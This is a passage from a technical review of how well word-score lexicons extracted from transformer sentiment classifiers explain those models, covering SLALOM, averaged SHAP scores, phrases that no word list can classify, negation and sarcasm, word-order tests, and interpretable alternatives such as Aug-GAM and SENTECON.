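Both scores are easy to recover from a model that follows the formula exactly, by running it on single words to get the values and then on pairs to get the importances. For example, the model outputs 0 for "the" and 3 for "great", and its output for "the great" is 88% of the way from 0 to 3. "Great" therefore has 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, times the weight of "the". The difference between their importances is the logarithm of 7.4, which is 2. The single-word scores that Geng and colleagues extracted from their simpler models correspond to the values but leave out the importances.

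Real models follow the formula only approximately, so the researchers instead fit the scores to many model outputs. One version uses random pairs of words from the review being explained. It took 2.0 seconds per review, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP with the same number of samples. A slower version uses copies of the review with up to five tokens missing.

On the artificial reviews, SLALOM's mean squared error was lower than the linear model's for every transformer, by 45% to 72% for BERT and DistilBERT but only 11% to 34% for GPT-2. Leemann and colleagues also removed up to ten random tokens from each of a set of real reviews and used each method's scores to predict how much the model's output would change. The slower version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation. LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation performed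 about equally, and the researchers suggest that their accuracy may be close to the limit for methods with one score per token.

Part of this advantage may come from the set-up. The slower version was fitted to reviews with a few tokens missing and tested on the same kind of reviews, while LIME and SHAP usually remove much larger parts of a text. A linear model fitted to the same slightly shortened reviews would have been a fairer comparison. SLALOM also has twice as many scores to adjust.

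SLALOM has no such advantage at ranking words. When the researchers deleted the highest-ranked tokens first, the model's score for the original class fell at least as much with SHAP's ranking as with the ranking from either version of SLALOM. The table shows averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and higher numbers mean larger drops.

| Method | IMDb film reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
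| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM, fitted to pairs of words | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| SLALOM, fitted to shortened reviews | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |

The version that best predicted the size of changes did much worse than SHAP at ranking words in Yelp reviews. A method with one score per word can therefore find the influential words even if it gets the size of their combined effect wrong.

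SLALOM also can't represent phrases whose meaning differs from that of their words. Its weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest word values, so if "not" has a value of −0.4 and "good" has +2, no importances can produce −1.5 for "not good". Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle this by scoring groups of words as well as single words. They masked random parts of texts and tested how well explanations could reconstruct the model's output. On long texts from three datasets, including film reviews, their method did up to 20% better than methods with one score per word.

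### When a sum still gives the right class

The theorem and most of these tests concern the size of the output, but many users only need the class. If all the words in a text have the same importance, SLALOM's output is the plain average of their values. The average is the sum divided by the number of words, so the average and the sum have the same sign. In that case, a lexicon that sums the values can match all of the model's classifications, even though it can never reproduce the size of its outputs.

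Differences in importance between words can reverse the sign of a review's total. Suppose a review contains "pleasant" and "lively", each with a value of +2 and an importance of 0, and "awful", with a value of −3 and an importance of 2. The other words are neutral. The values add up to +1, so a lexicon of values classifies the review as positive. SLALOM weights "awful" 7.39 times as heavily as each positive word, so the weighted total is 2 + 2 − 22.2 = −18.2 and the review is classified as negative. In general, the sign changes when the words on the side with the smaller total value are important enough to outweigh the other side. The totals here are 4 and 3, so "awful" needs more than 4/3 times the weight of each positive word, which requires an importance only about 0.29 higher.

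A different lexicon would get this right. SLALOM divides by a sum of positive weights, which can't affect the sign, so its sign is always that of

Σ exp(m(w)) · v(w)

This is an ordinary sum with one fixed score per word. In the example, "pleasant" and "lively" score +2 each and "awful" scores −22.2. If a model followed SLALOM exactly, with the same values and importances in every text, a lexicon of these products would classify every text as the model does.

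If the model adds a constant base value b to the weighted average, the score that gives the right class becomes exp(m(w)) · (v(w) + b). With b = 0.6, "the" needs a score of 0.6 even though its value is zero. The constant has to be multiplied by the total weight of the words in the text, so adding 0.6 once to the lexicon's total would not be enough.

Even when such a lexicon exists, averaging SHAP scores may not find it. SHAP divides the size of the model's output among the words in a text, and that size depends on which other words are present. Training a logistic regression on the source model's classifications would be a more direct way to look for scores that reproduce them.

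Leemann and colleagues also fitted their scores to real reviews one at a time, so the 70% improvement doesn't show that one value and one importance per word would work across a whole collection. In a case study, they scored about 1,200 tokens from 15 film reviews and looked for words that a BERT classifier treated as both important and strongly negative. These included "somehow", "probably", "maybe", "however" and "surprised", none of which is plainly negative. Four small edits, such as adding some of these words, changed a review's classification from positive to negative while leaving its content essentially the same. A lexicon with only the values would have listed these words as negative but could not have shown which would still matter in a full-length review.

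### What an average over texts hides

In a weighted average, a word's effect depends on the words around it, because adding a word moves the output towards its value. Suppose "decent" has a value of 1 and an importance of 2. Adding it to "great" lowers the output from 3 to 2, while adding it to "the" raises the output from 0 to 0.88. If an empty text has an output of 0, the Shapley value of "decent" is 0 in the first text and +0.94 in the second. Both are correct, but a lexicon can contain only one number per word, and the average Shapley value across texts depends on how often "decent" occurs in enthusiastic reviews.

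Even a neutral word gets a score this way. "The" has a Shapley value of about −0.18 in "the great", because it dilutes the praise, and would get +0.18 next to an equally strong negative word. Its average score across the collection is near zero if there is as much praise as criticism, and slightly negative if there is mostly praise.

The XLex entries show how common such reversals are. The fixed score has the wrong sign in 26% of the occurrences of "new" and half of the occurrences of "china". These figures depend on SHAP's sign being correct in each sentence, which it may not be.

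The way a builder combines the scores also affects which words end up at the top of the list. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that adding up a word's scores favours frequent words, since even "the" collects many small errors, while averaging favours rare words that mattered once. They worked with explanations that mark an occurrence of a word as influential if the model usually keeps its answer when other words in the text change. Their remedy compares a word's share of all influential occurrences with its share of the rest:

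score = (1/α) · (share of influential occurrences) − (1/α − 1) · (share of other occurrences)

Here α is the assumed probability that an occurrence marked as influential is truly influential. With α = 0.5, a word that makes up 3% of the influential occurrences and 5% of the others scores 2 · 3% − 5% = 1%. A rarer word that makes up 1% of the influential occurrences and 0.05% of the others scores 1.95%, so it ranks higher. In an example with a BERT model that detects spam reviews of toys, removing the top words from this ranking affected the model more than removing the top words by sum or by average. The ranking reduces noise, but it still gives each word a single number per class, so it can't show that a word's effect varies.

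### Local and averaged scores against causal effects

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how averaging affects SHAP scores for sentiment. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small rather than words, so their results apply to lexicons only by analogy. To get these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features. It produced 32,768 features from one of GPT-2's layers, most of which are inactive in any one sentence.

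The researchers trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features. One was linear and the other was a small neural network that used only 116 of the features. They used SHAP and two gradient methods to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output. To measure causal effects, they switched a feature off or strengthened it inside GPT-2 and recorded how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

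For 100 sentences, SHAP scores for the sentence itself were compared with average scores over 2,000 sentences. The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlates with the effect of switching a feature off, counting only features that were active in the sentence. "Size" ignores the signs, and "direction" takes them into account.

| Probe | What the scores predict | Scores for the sentence | Average scores |
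|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | Size | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural network | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The averages predicted which features had large effects at least as well as the sentence's own scores did, and clearly better for the neural network. But they tended to get the direction of those effects wrong. The sentence's own scores predicted the direction better in 88% of sentences with the linear probe and 92% with the neural network, although their correlations were weak too.

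Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. For the linear probe, part of this loss comes from how they computed the average. They multiplied each feature's weight by the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 scored sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly due to chance. If a feature has a weight of +2 and its average activation is 0.30 in the scored sentences and 0.33 in the background sentences, its average score is −0.06, even though the feature pushes the probe towards positive whenever it is strongly active.

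XLex avoids this problem because it averages only over sentences that contain the word. Its averages can still hide real changes of sign between sentences, as with "new" and "china", but they don't cancel out merely because two samples are alike. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against averaging over a whole dataset than against averaging over a word's occurrences.

The attribution methods also agreed with one another more than with the effects on GPT-2, measured by strengthening each of the 116 features. With the neural network, the sizes of the methods' scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but 0.20 to 0.28 with the sizes of the effects. For direction, the correlations with the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

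However, the scores explained the probes while the interventions changed GPT-2, so a score could describe a probe correctly and still fail to predict GPT-2's next word. The correlations were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 individual results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

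Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect they knew in advance. They deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one, using 100 sentence pairs for each kind of edit. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions.

The next test was whether the attribution scores could pick out the features that the edit had changed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. For insertions, SHAP scored 0.792, and its local and averaged scores did equally well. For deletions, the local scores reached only 0.520 and the averages 0.509.

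The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. Another possible reason is that a feature that responded to the deleted word is often inactive afterwards, which leaves little for the scores to explain. A lexicon has the same difficulty with absent words, such as the praise missing from a lukewarm restaurant review.

As a control, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether spotting sentiment words was enough for the task. A logistic regression on sentiment-lexicon words classified 62.9% of 10,103 new sentences correctly, compared with 76.1% for the linear probe. The activity of the most important features was also almost unrelated to whether a sentence contained a listed sentiment word (average correlation 0.06). GPT-2's features therefore contain information about sentiment that such a list lacks. It is less clear how much of that information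 depends on context, because a lexicon that scored the whole vocabulary might have come closer to the probe's accuracy.

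## Sentences and words on which the lexicon misleads

A word list misrepresents some sentences whatever scores its words have, because the sentiment comes from a combination of words, which a sum of fixed scores cannot represent.

### Four phrases that no word list can classify

In company news, widening losses are bad and narrowing losses are good, while for profits it is the other way round:

| | widened | narrowed |
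|---|---|---|
| **losses** | negative | positive |
| **profits** | positive | negative |

Let L, P, W and N be the scores of "losses", "profits", "widened" and "narrowed", and let c be a constant that the lexicon adds to every text. To classify all four phrases correctly, the lexicon needs:

L + W + c < 0 and P + N + c < 0

L + N + c > 0 and P + W + c > 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives L + P + W + N + 2c < 0. Adding the two in the second line gives L + P + W + N + 2c > 0. These cannot both be true, so no scores work, whether c is zero or not. Dividing by the number of words doesn't help, because every phrase has two. SLALOM fails too, because its output also has the same sign as a sum of fixed scores.

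A lexicon can get three of the four phrases right. If it scores "losses" −1, "profits" +1, "widened" 0 and "narrowed" +2, its only error is "profits narrowed", which is negative but scores +3.

Averaging attribution scores may do worse than that. Suppose a model gives log odds of −3 for the negative phrases, +3 for the positive ones and 0 for an empty text or a single word. Each word's Shapley value is then half the phrase's log odds. If all four phrases are equally common, every word averages zero and the lexicon has no answer for any of them. If the source texts contain "losses widened" 60 times and the other phrases 20 times each, "losses" and "widened" both average −0.75, and the other two words average zero:

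| Phrase | Model | Averaged lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| losses widened | −3 | −1.5 |
| losses narrowed | +3 | −0.75 |
| profits widened | +3 | −0.75 |
| profits narrowed | −3 | 0 |

The model's answer depends on all four words, but a reader of this list would conclude that "widened" makes the answer more negative and that "profits" and "narrowed" have no effect.

Many financial terms take their sentiment from the words around them. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo et al., 2013), which introduced the Financial PhraseBank, describes a word list with 252 entries for things that are good news when they rise, such as operating profit, and 95 for things that are bad news when they rise, such as liabilities. Most of these terms are neutral until a word like "increase" or "plummet" gives them a direction.

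Malo and colleagues trained a classifier on the order and type of the listed terms in each sentence. On the 2,259 sentences that all the annotators labelled the same way, it had an F1 of 0.74 for positive sentences and 0.81 for negative ones. Counting Loughran-McDonald words gave 0.20 and 0.22. The classifier also had a much larger word list and learned from labelled sentences, so the gap doesn't show how much the direction words contributed.

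### Negation and "anything but fabulous"

The same proof shows that no scores for "good", "bad" and "not" can make "good" and "not bad" positive while making "bad" and "not good" negative. A transformer can use the position of "not" to work out which word it applies to, but a lexicon cannot. Someone who sees a negative score for "not" may conclude that the model treats the word itself as a complaint.

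Transformers don't always handle negation well. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, collected 836 sentences that BERT, two older neural networks and a word-count classifier all got wrong, 97 of which contained a negation. In 80% of the correctly classified sentences with a negation, it did not apply to the words that expressed the sentiment, so ignoring it did no harm. This was true of only 25% of the incorrectly classified ones. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned to ignore most negations. A lexicon without "not" could closely match such a model's decisions, because both would make the same mistakes.

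Geng and colleagues discuss a harder case, the phrase "anything but fabulous". Their lexicon cannot detect that the phrase is negative, because it scores "fabulous" as positive in every context. But they consider it debatable whether the word itself stops being positive in this phrase.

Whether the positive score for "fabulous" is wrong in "anything but fabulous" depends on what the score is supposed to describe. If it describes English, the score is right. The phrase is a criticism only because "fabulous" is praise, and "anything but terrible" would be a compliment. If it describes the model, the answer depends on the comparison used to measure the word's effect. Replacing "fabulous" with "terrible" raises the output of a model that handles the phrase correctly, while the lexicon predicts a lower output, so by this comparison the word's effect is the reverse of its score. A Shapley value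 could still be positive, as it was for "good" in "not good".

A reader who sees "fabulous" highlighted as positive will probably conclude that it counted in the review's favour. The Shapley value would support that conclusion, but the replacement test would not.

### Contrast, hedging and sarcasm

"The food was bland but the service was wonderful" and "the service was wonderful but the food was bland" contain the same words, so a lexicon gives them the same score. Many readers would take the first as mild praise and the second as a mild complaint, because the clause after "but" tends to matter more to the overall judgment. A transformer can learn to use the order of the clauses, but a reader relying on the lexicon would wrongly conclude that the model only weighed "bland" against "wonderful."

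Mixed sentiment was the largest group of difficult sentences that Barnes and colleagues discuss, with 185 of the 836. Nearly a third of these contained a "but" clause. People find mixed sentiment hard too, and in 34 of the 185 sentences the annotator thought the original human label was completely wrong.

Hedging mostly affects the strength of a judgement. "Could be excellent" is weaker praise than "is excellent", and "could be terrible" is weaker criticism than "is terrible". A single score for "could" cannot represent both effects, because it would have to lower positive totals and raise negative ones. Conditional phrases can also reverse the class. A film that "would have been outstanding" with a better ending was not outstanding, but the lexicon still adds the full score for "outstanding", so the explanation shows firm praise when the model may have responded to disappointment.

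Sarcastic writers use positive words to complain. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) describes a customer's message that a support vector machine and two non-transformer neural networks classified as positive because it contained "Awesome". A method that tracked negation classified it correctly, but only because the message also contained "not" and "able".

A transformer can use the clash between the praise in a sarcastic sentence and the situation the sentence describes, although it may not succeed. One sentence that Barnes and colleagues collected calls a film "Better at putting you to sleep than a sound machine." When a model does recognize a sarcastic complaint containing "awesome", the word may have made the output more negative, but a reader of the lexicon would conclude that the model reached a negative answer in spite of it.

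### Expectations and changes of meaning

Investors often judge results against a forecast, so "profit fell less than expected" can be good news and "profit rose less than expected" bad news. "More than expected" reverses both. This is the four-phrase problem with "fell" and "rose" in place of "losses" and "profits". A reader of the lexicon would conclude that "fell" makes the model's output more negative, even in a sentence where the output was positive because the fall was small.

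A transformer can combine the direction with the comparison if the text states both. If the text gives only the profit, neither the model nor the lexicon can determine whether the profit beat the forecast. Malo and colleagues reviewed 300 of their classifier's errors and found that the classifier needed more context in 43% of them.

Words also change meaning between fields. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, uses the example of "haunting", which is praise for a horror film and criticism for a romantic comedy. A transformer can use the word "horror" elsewhere in the review to tell which is meant. A lexicon extracted from reviews of both kinds averages the two effects, so its reader may conclude that "haunting" barely matters to the model. If the lexicon is extracted only from reviews of horror films, the score will suit those reviews, but the reader may wrongly expect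 the model to treat "haunting" as praise in any review.

### How much word order matters

All this would matter little if transformers made most of their decisions from single words, and on short reviews they often seem to. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the words in SST-2 film-review sentences that BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, had classified correctly. Half the sentences were positive, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but the models still classified 84% correctly. Shuffling three-word chunks instead of single words raised this to 91%. On a different task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, shuffling the words reduced accuracy to 51%.

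Many of these sentences contain one word that determines their sentiment in any word order, such as "thrilling" in "the film's performances are thrilling". Pham and colleagues used LIME to find the most important word in each sentence that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five of its shuffled versions. An existing dictionary of positive and negative words contained 57% of these words. When the word was listed as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was listed as negative, the sentence was negative 94% of the time.

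The researchers conclude that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the SST-2 sentences, but their direct evidence covers about 37%. About 65% of the sentences survived all five shuffles, and the dictionary listed the top word for 57% of those. Finding the top word also required running the model. Even so, a lexicon could explain many of these decisions well.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they rely on word order. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped, then trained it on SST-2. Its accuracy on shuffled sentences was 77%, compared with 84% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, but the two were almost equally accurate on normal sentences (94.2% and 94.5%). An analyst therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy how much context a lexicon will lose.

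Shuffling tests whether a model needs the order of the words, but a lexicon also loses the effects of word combinations. "Widened losses" is as bad as "losses widened", so a model could classify all four of the earlier phrases correctly and give the same answers after shuffling, even though no word list could reproduce those answers.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025) swapped neighbouring words in longer laptop and restaurant reviews whose sentiment changed at least twice, and prompted four Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models to classify them. The average agreement between a model's answers before and after the swaps was 0.67 for reviews that stated the sentiment openly and 0.54 for those that only implied it. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, it was 0.80 and 0.61. Word order thus seems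 to matter more in texts without obvious sentiment words, where a lexicon is also least useful.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) reports a larger effect on 1,583 full-length film reviews. Two prompted models, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, were about 93% accurate on the original reviews, excluding the few on which they were less than 95% confident. After shuffling, Phi-3.5 was 59% accurate and Mixtral was 67% accurate on all the reviews. Nearly all the errors were positive reviews that the models classified as negative. Phi-3.5 classified only 18% of the shuffled positive reviews correctly.

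This drop probably overstates how much the models rely on word order. The prompt asked whether the review was positive, and the models may have answered "no" because the text was garbled. Of four classifiers trained on the same two models' internal states, three scored between 80% and 82% on the shuffled reviews and the fourth scored 66%. The internal states therefore contained a lot of information about sentiment that the prompted answers did not reflect.

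### Where GPT-2 processes words and context

Hatua used activation patching to test which of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, respond to single words and which to context. The method runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "good" and "not good", then copies one layer's internal numbers from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. Here the output came from a linear classifier that predicted sentiment from GPT-2's last layer with 95% accuracy.

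When Hatua replaced a positive word with a negative one, the first four layers responded most strongly. Their response to a given word also varied little between sentences. A measure of this variability averaged 0.038 in the first four layers and 0.356 in the other eight. The early layers may therefore contain something like a fixed score for each word, but a word's effect depends far more on context by the time the model produces an answer.

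A second experiment used 8,000 sentence pairs covering negation, sarcasm, comparison, changes of field and other constructions. The last four layers accounted for 46% of the total effect, the middle four for 39% and the first four for 15%. Negation and sarcasm had their strongest effect in the last layer. Changes of field were an exception and peaked in the third layer.

These percentages show where in the network the changes had their effects, not that 46% of a sentiment decision depends on context. The 8,000 pairs also included plain word swaps, such as "wonderful" for "horrible". These too had their strongest effect in the last layer, although similar swaps in the earlier experiment had peaked in the first. The division between early layers for words and late layers for context is therefore less clear than Hatua's conclusion suggests. The increase in variability is more useful to a lexicon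 builder, but Hatua tested only GPT-2, on sentences constructed for the experiment.

### A false finding from word counts

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) shows how these errors can together lead to a wrong conclusion about people. Chen counted negative words such as "crisis" and emphatic words such as "absolutely", "never" and "everyone" in 85 interviews with four commentators on economics and politics, then calculated the correlation between the two monthly counts. The correlation was high for all four speakers, as if they became more certain when they were more pessimistic. Two published lists of certainty words gave the same result.

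Chen then had a language model label each of the 32,625 sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral.

| Speaker | Correlation from word counts | Correlation from the language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Dalio | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Cathie Wood | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Kenneth Rogoff | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Peter Zeihan | 0.93 | −0.22 |

A sentiment lexicon can misread negation, words with more than one meaning, and weakening words. A word list for certainty made these errors on Dalio's sentences. It marked 547 of them as highly certain, but a language model labelled 135 of those hedged and 88 neutral, or 41% in total. In one, Dalio said he was "never absolutely totally confident", and the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. It also counted "certain" in "a certain body" and "clear" in "sort of clear".

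Part of the false correlation may come from Chen's published formula, which divides each month's word count by the average length of an interview instead of the total length of that month's interviews. A month with four interviews would therefore score four times as high as a month with one, for both negative and emphatic words, even if the speaker talked in the same way. This alone would make the two scores rise and fall together. The language model's figures are shares of sentences, so they don't have this problem, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.21 can't be due only to the model classifying sentences more accurately.

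Chen also concludes that the speakers hedge more when they are negative. The monthly correlations support this for three of the four speakers (0.68 to 0.88). But when Chen compared two language models on samples of single sentences, both models' scores showed almost no correlation between negative and hedged sentences (about 0.01) and a weak positive one between negative and emphatic sentences (0.18 and 0.12). The study has no human labels to show which result is right. It gives good reason to reject the finding from word counts, but not enough to accept the opposite.

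### Finding the texts that mislead

An analyst can find where a lexicon misleads by running it and its source model on the same new texts. The analyst converts the lexicon's sums to the scale of the model's log odds, sorts the texts by the difference between the two scores, then reads those with the largest differences and marks the constructions they contain. A program can search for "not", "but", "could" and "than expected", but a person has to identify sarcasm.

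The analyst should do the same for a random sample of texts on which the two agree, since a construction may be common among the disagreements only because it is common everywhere. Suppose the lexicon and the model disagree on 200 of 1,000 texts, and "but" occurs in 90 of these and in 120 of the other 800. The lexicon and the model then agree on 57% of the texts with "but" (120 of 210) and 86% of the rest (680 of 790), so the lexicon is a worse guide to the model's decisions on texts with "but".

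The lexicon can also match the model's answer by accident. It may score the phrase "losses narrowed" as negative but still label the report positive, as the model does, because the report contains enough other favourable words. To detect this, the analyst can replace "narrowed" with "widened" in sentences about losses and in sentences about profits. The lexicon's scores imply the same change in both. If the model's output falls in one group and rises in the other, the scores of these two words do not explain its answers, even where the labels match.

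Unless such tests show otherwise for a particular model, nobody should offer the lexicon as an explanation of the model's answer for these classes of text:

- financial texts that depend on whether a quantity rose or fell, or on how it compared with expectations
- texts in which a negation, a hedge or a condition applies to one of the highest-scoring words
- texts that contain both praise and criticism, especially on either side of "but"
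- complaints and social media posts in which sarcasm is common
- texts that imply a judgement without using clear sentiment words
- texts from a different field than the lexicon's source texts
- any text on which the lexicon and the model give different answers

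## Making the lexicon the classifier, or adding context to it

If a lexicon fails these tests, an organisation can use it as the classifier instead of presenting it as an explanation of the transformer. The lexicon's word scores would then explain the decisions exactly. However, XLex is probably much less accurate than its source model, even when combined with the Loughran-McDonald dictionary. Some researchers have tried to narrow this gap with better dictionaries or rules for context. Others keep the transformer and retrain it so that lexicon words explain its decisions.

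### A phrase dictionary built with BERT

*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) describes Aug-GAM, a method that uses a language model to build a dictionary and then no longer needs the model. The published version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023), renames the method Aug-Linear.

The program lists the words and short phrases in a text and runs each of them through BERT separately, as if it were a whole text. Averaging BERT's output over the tokens gives one vector per entry. The program adds up the vectors of all the entries and fits a linear formula to the total, using human labels:

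log odds = β + w · [φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)]

Here φ(xᵢ) is the vector of entry i, and β and w are the numbers learned in training. As with the support vector machine in the 2022 comparison of source models, applying the formula to each vector separately gives the same total. Each entry therefore contributes w · φ(xᵢ), a single number that doesn't depend on the rest of the text. The builder computes it once per entry and stores it. In this invented example, each vector has only two numbers and w is (2, −1):

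| Entry | Vector | Stored coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | (0.1, 0.5) | −0.3 |
| "good" | (0.9, 0.1) | +1.7 |
| "not good" | (−0.5, 1.2) | −2.2 |
| Sum | (0.5, 1.8) | −0.8 |

Applying w to the summed vector gives 2 × 0.5 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is also the sum of the three coefficients. The dictionary therefore reproduces the trained classifier exactly.

The exact match holds only for texts whose entries are all in the dictionary. When a text contains a new phrase, the user can run BERT on it to compute its coefficient or leave it out. Leaving it out makes the dictionary a slightly different classifier, but its explanations still match its own answers exactly.

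### Accuracy and phrase length

Singh and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, because vectors from a fine-tuned model worked considerably better. They tested the dictionary on Financial PhraseBank sentences and two sets of film-review sentences:

| Classifier | PhraseBank | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on word and phrase counts | 85.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
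| Linear model on BERT vectors of single words | 86.4% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| Aug-GAM | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% |

Aug-GAM closes 43% to 60% of the gap between the count-based model and BERT. The PhraseBank figures leave out neutral sentences, as the XLex tests did, so they also overstate how well the classifiers would do on ordinary financial news.

The second row shows the same method restricted to single words. It does about as well as counting, so the gain of five to six points over that row comes from the phrases. The method can learn from phrases because it fits only one vector w, however many phrases there are. A count-based model needs a separate weight for each phrase, and 91% of the three-word phrases in the PhraseBank training data occur only once.

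A dictionary that includes phrases captures some of the context that a list of single words loses. In a dictionary trained on SST-2, "not very" has a negative coefficient and "without resorting" a positive one. "Not bad" is positive although "not" and "bad" are both negative. With two-word entries, a dictionary can classify "losses narrowed" and "profits narrowed" correctly, but these entries don't capture the link between "losses" and "narrowed" when several other words stand between them.

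Adding phrases makes the list much harder to read. The PhraseBank training data contain 7,169 distinct words, 28,481 distinct two-word phrases and 39,597 distinct three-word phrases. If the dictionary includes all three lengths, a 20-word sentence has 57 entries (20 + 19 + 18). A word in the middle belongs to six of them, so a reader has to look up all six to know its effect. Some of the list can be cut. For a PhraseBank model with phrases of up to four words, accuracy improved when Singh and colleagues removed the half of the coefficients closest to zero.

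They call the coefficients considerably more faithful than LIME or SHAP scores. This is true of the dictionary's own decisions, but the coefficients don't describe how fine-tuned BERT classifies a sentence. BERT only processed each phrase alone, and the weights w came from human labels. The difference in accuracy on SST-2 means the two classifiers disagree on at least 5.5% of sentences.

An organisation can also use the dictionary and BERT together. When the dictionary classified the half of the texts on which it was most confident and BERT classified the rest, average accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. Half of the decisions then have an exact explanation, but those without one are the less clear-cut decisions, which people are more likely to question.

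### Hand-written rules for context

A shifter is a word or pattern that changes the score of another word. *Domain-Specific Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis using Contextual Shifter Patterns* combines automatically generated lexicons for economics and finance with hand-written shifter patterns. It reports results competitive with those of a deep neural network.

A single pattern can solve the problem of widening and narrowing losses, which no list of fixed scores can. Suppose "losses" scores −1, "profits" scores +1, and "narrowed" has no score of its own but reverses the sign of the noun it applies to:

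| Phrase | Noun's score | Effect of the verb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| losses widened | −1 | none | −1 |
| losses narrowed | −1 | reversed | +1 |
| profits widened | +1 | none | +1 |
| profits narrowed | +1 | reversed | −1 |

The explanation is still exact if it shows which pattern changed which score. The reader has to inspect the patterns as well as the words, especially how each pattern finds the word it applies to. In "profits rose as losses narrowed", a pattern that reverses every score in the sentence would turn "profits" negative. Two patterns can also apply to the same word. Experts have to write new patterns for each field.

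SLALOM's second score per word, its importance, is a more limited form of context because it can't reverse another word's effect.

### Scoring categories instead of words

*SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) keeps a lexicon's categories but replaces word counting with a language model. It starts from a lexicon such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), whose categories mostly concern psychology and social life. Lin and Morency used 52 of these categories. For each one, *SENTECON* averages the vectors that the language model MPNet gives to the category's words. It then computes the vector of a new sentence and measures its similarity to each average. The 52 similarities are the sentence's category scores, and a linear formula uses them to classify the sentence.

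A variant called SenteCon+ averages the vectors of whole sentences that contain the category's words, taken from unlabelled text in the same field. The table shows accuracy on film-review sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDb):

| Method, starting from LIWC | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each category's words | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| Also counting words with similar meanings | 78.7% | 81.4% |
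| SenteCon | 86.5% | 84.2% |
| SenteCon+ | 88.0% | 86.3% |

On SST, more than half of the improvement came from recognising words that the lexicon lacked. Scoring the whole sentence with MPNet added another 8 to 9 points.

Fifty-two category scores are easier to read than thousands of words, and the final formula gives the exact weight of each category. But no list of words shows why a sentence scores high on a category such as anger, because the score is a similarity between vectors inside MPNet.

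Readers therefore need to check whether the category names are still accurate. Lin and Morency asked people to rate 100 lines of television dialogue on all 52 categories, with six ratings for each. SenteCon's scores correlated with these ratings much more strongly than word counts did. After they fine-tuned MPNet on that kind of dialogue, SenteCon's correlation fell well below the one for word counts. So after fine-tuning, a score labelled "anger" may help the classifier without measuring anger.

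### Rules extracted from neurons

Geng, Xing and colleagues, a different team from the one that compared five source models in 2022, look for rules inside a trained classifier. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, used a six-layer DistilBERT model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each neuron (one of the numbers in a layer's output), they looked for the threshold t that best separates one emotion from the others:

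purity(t) = share of the emotion's tweets at or above t + share of other tweets below t

A neuron with a purity of 2 separates the emotion perfectly, and one with a purity of 1 is useless. Average purity rose from about 1.1 in the first layer to about 1.8 in the last. The researchers kept the 15 purest neurons for each emotion, treated each one as true or false, and used a decision tree to reduce the combinations to short rules.

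The last layer's rules classified 80.58% of the test tweets correctly, almost the same as DistilBERT's 80.59%. But the rules and the model could agree on as few as 61% of the tweets if they misclassified different tweets. The researchers did not report agreement for DistilBERT. They did measure it for simpler networks on four small tasks, where it was between 90% and 93%.

The 114 rules are also unreadable as they stand, because each combines about four or five neurons. To translate them, the researchers masked one word at a time and noted which words changed a neuron from true to false. They then recorded each word's position, such as near the end of the sentence or after the verb. This produced a list of word rules, such as "sad" at the end or "lost" after the subject.

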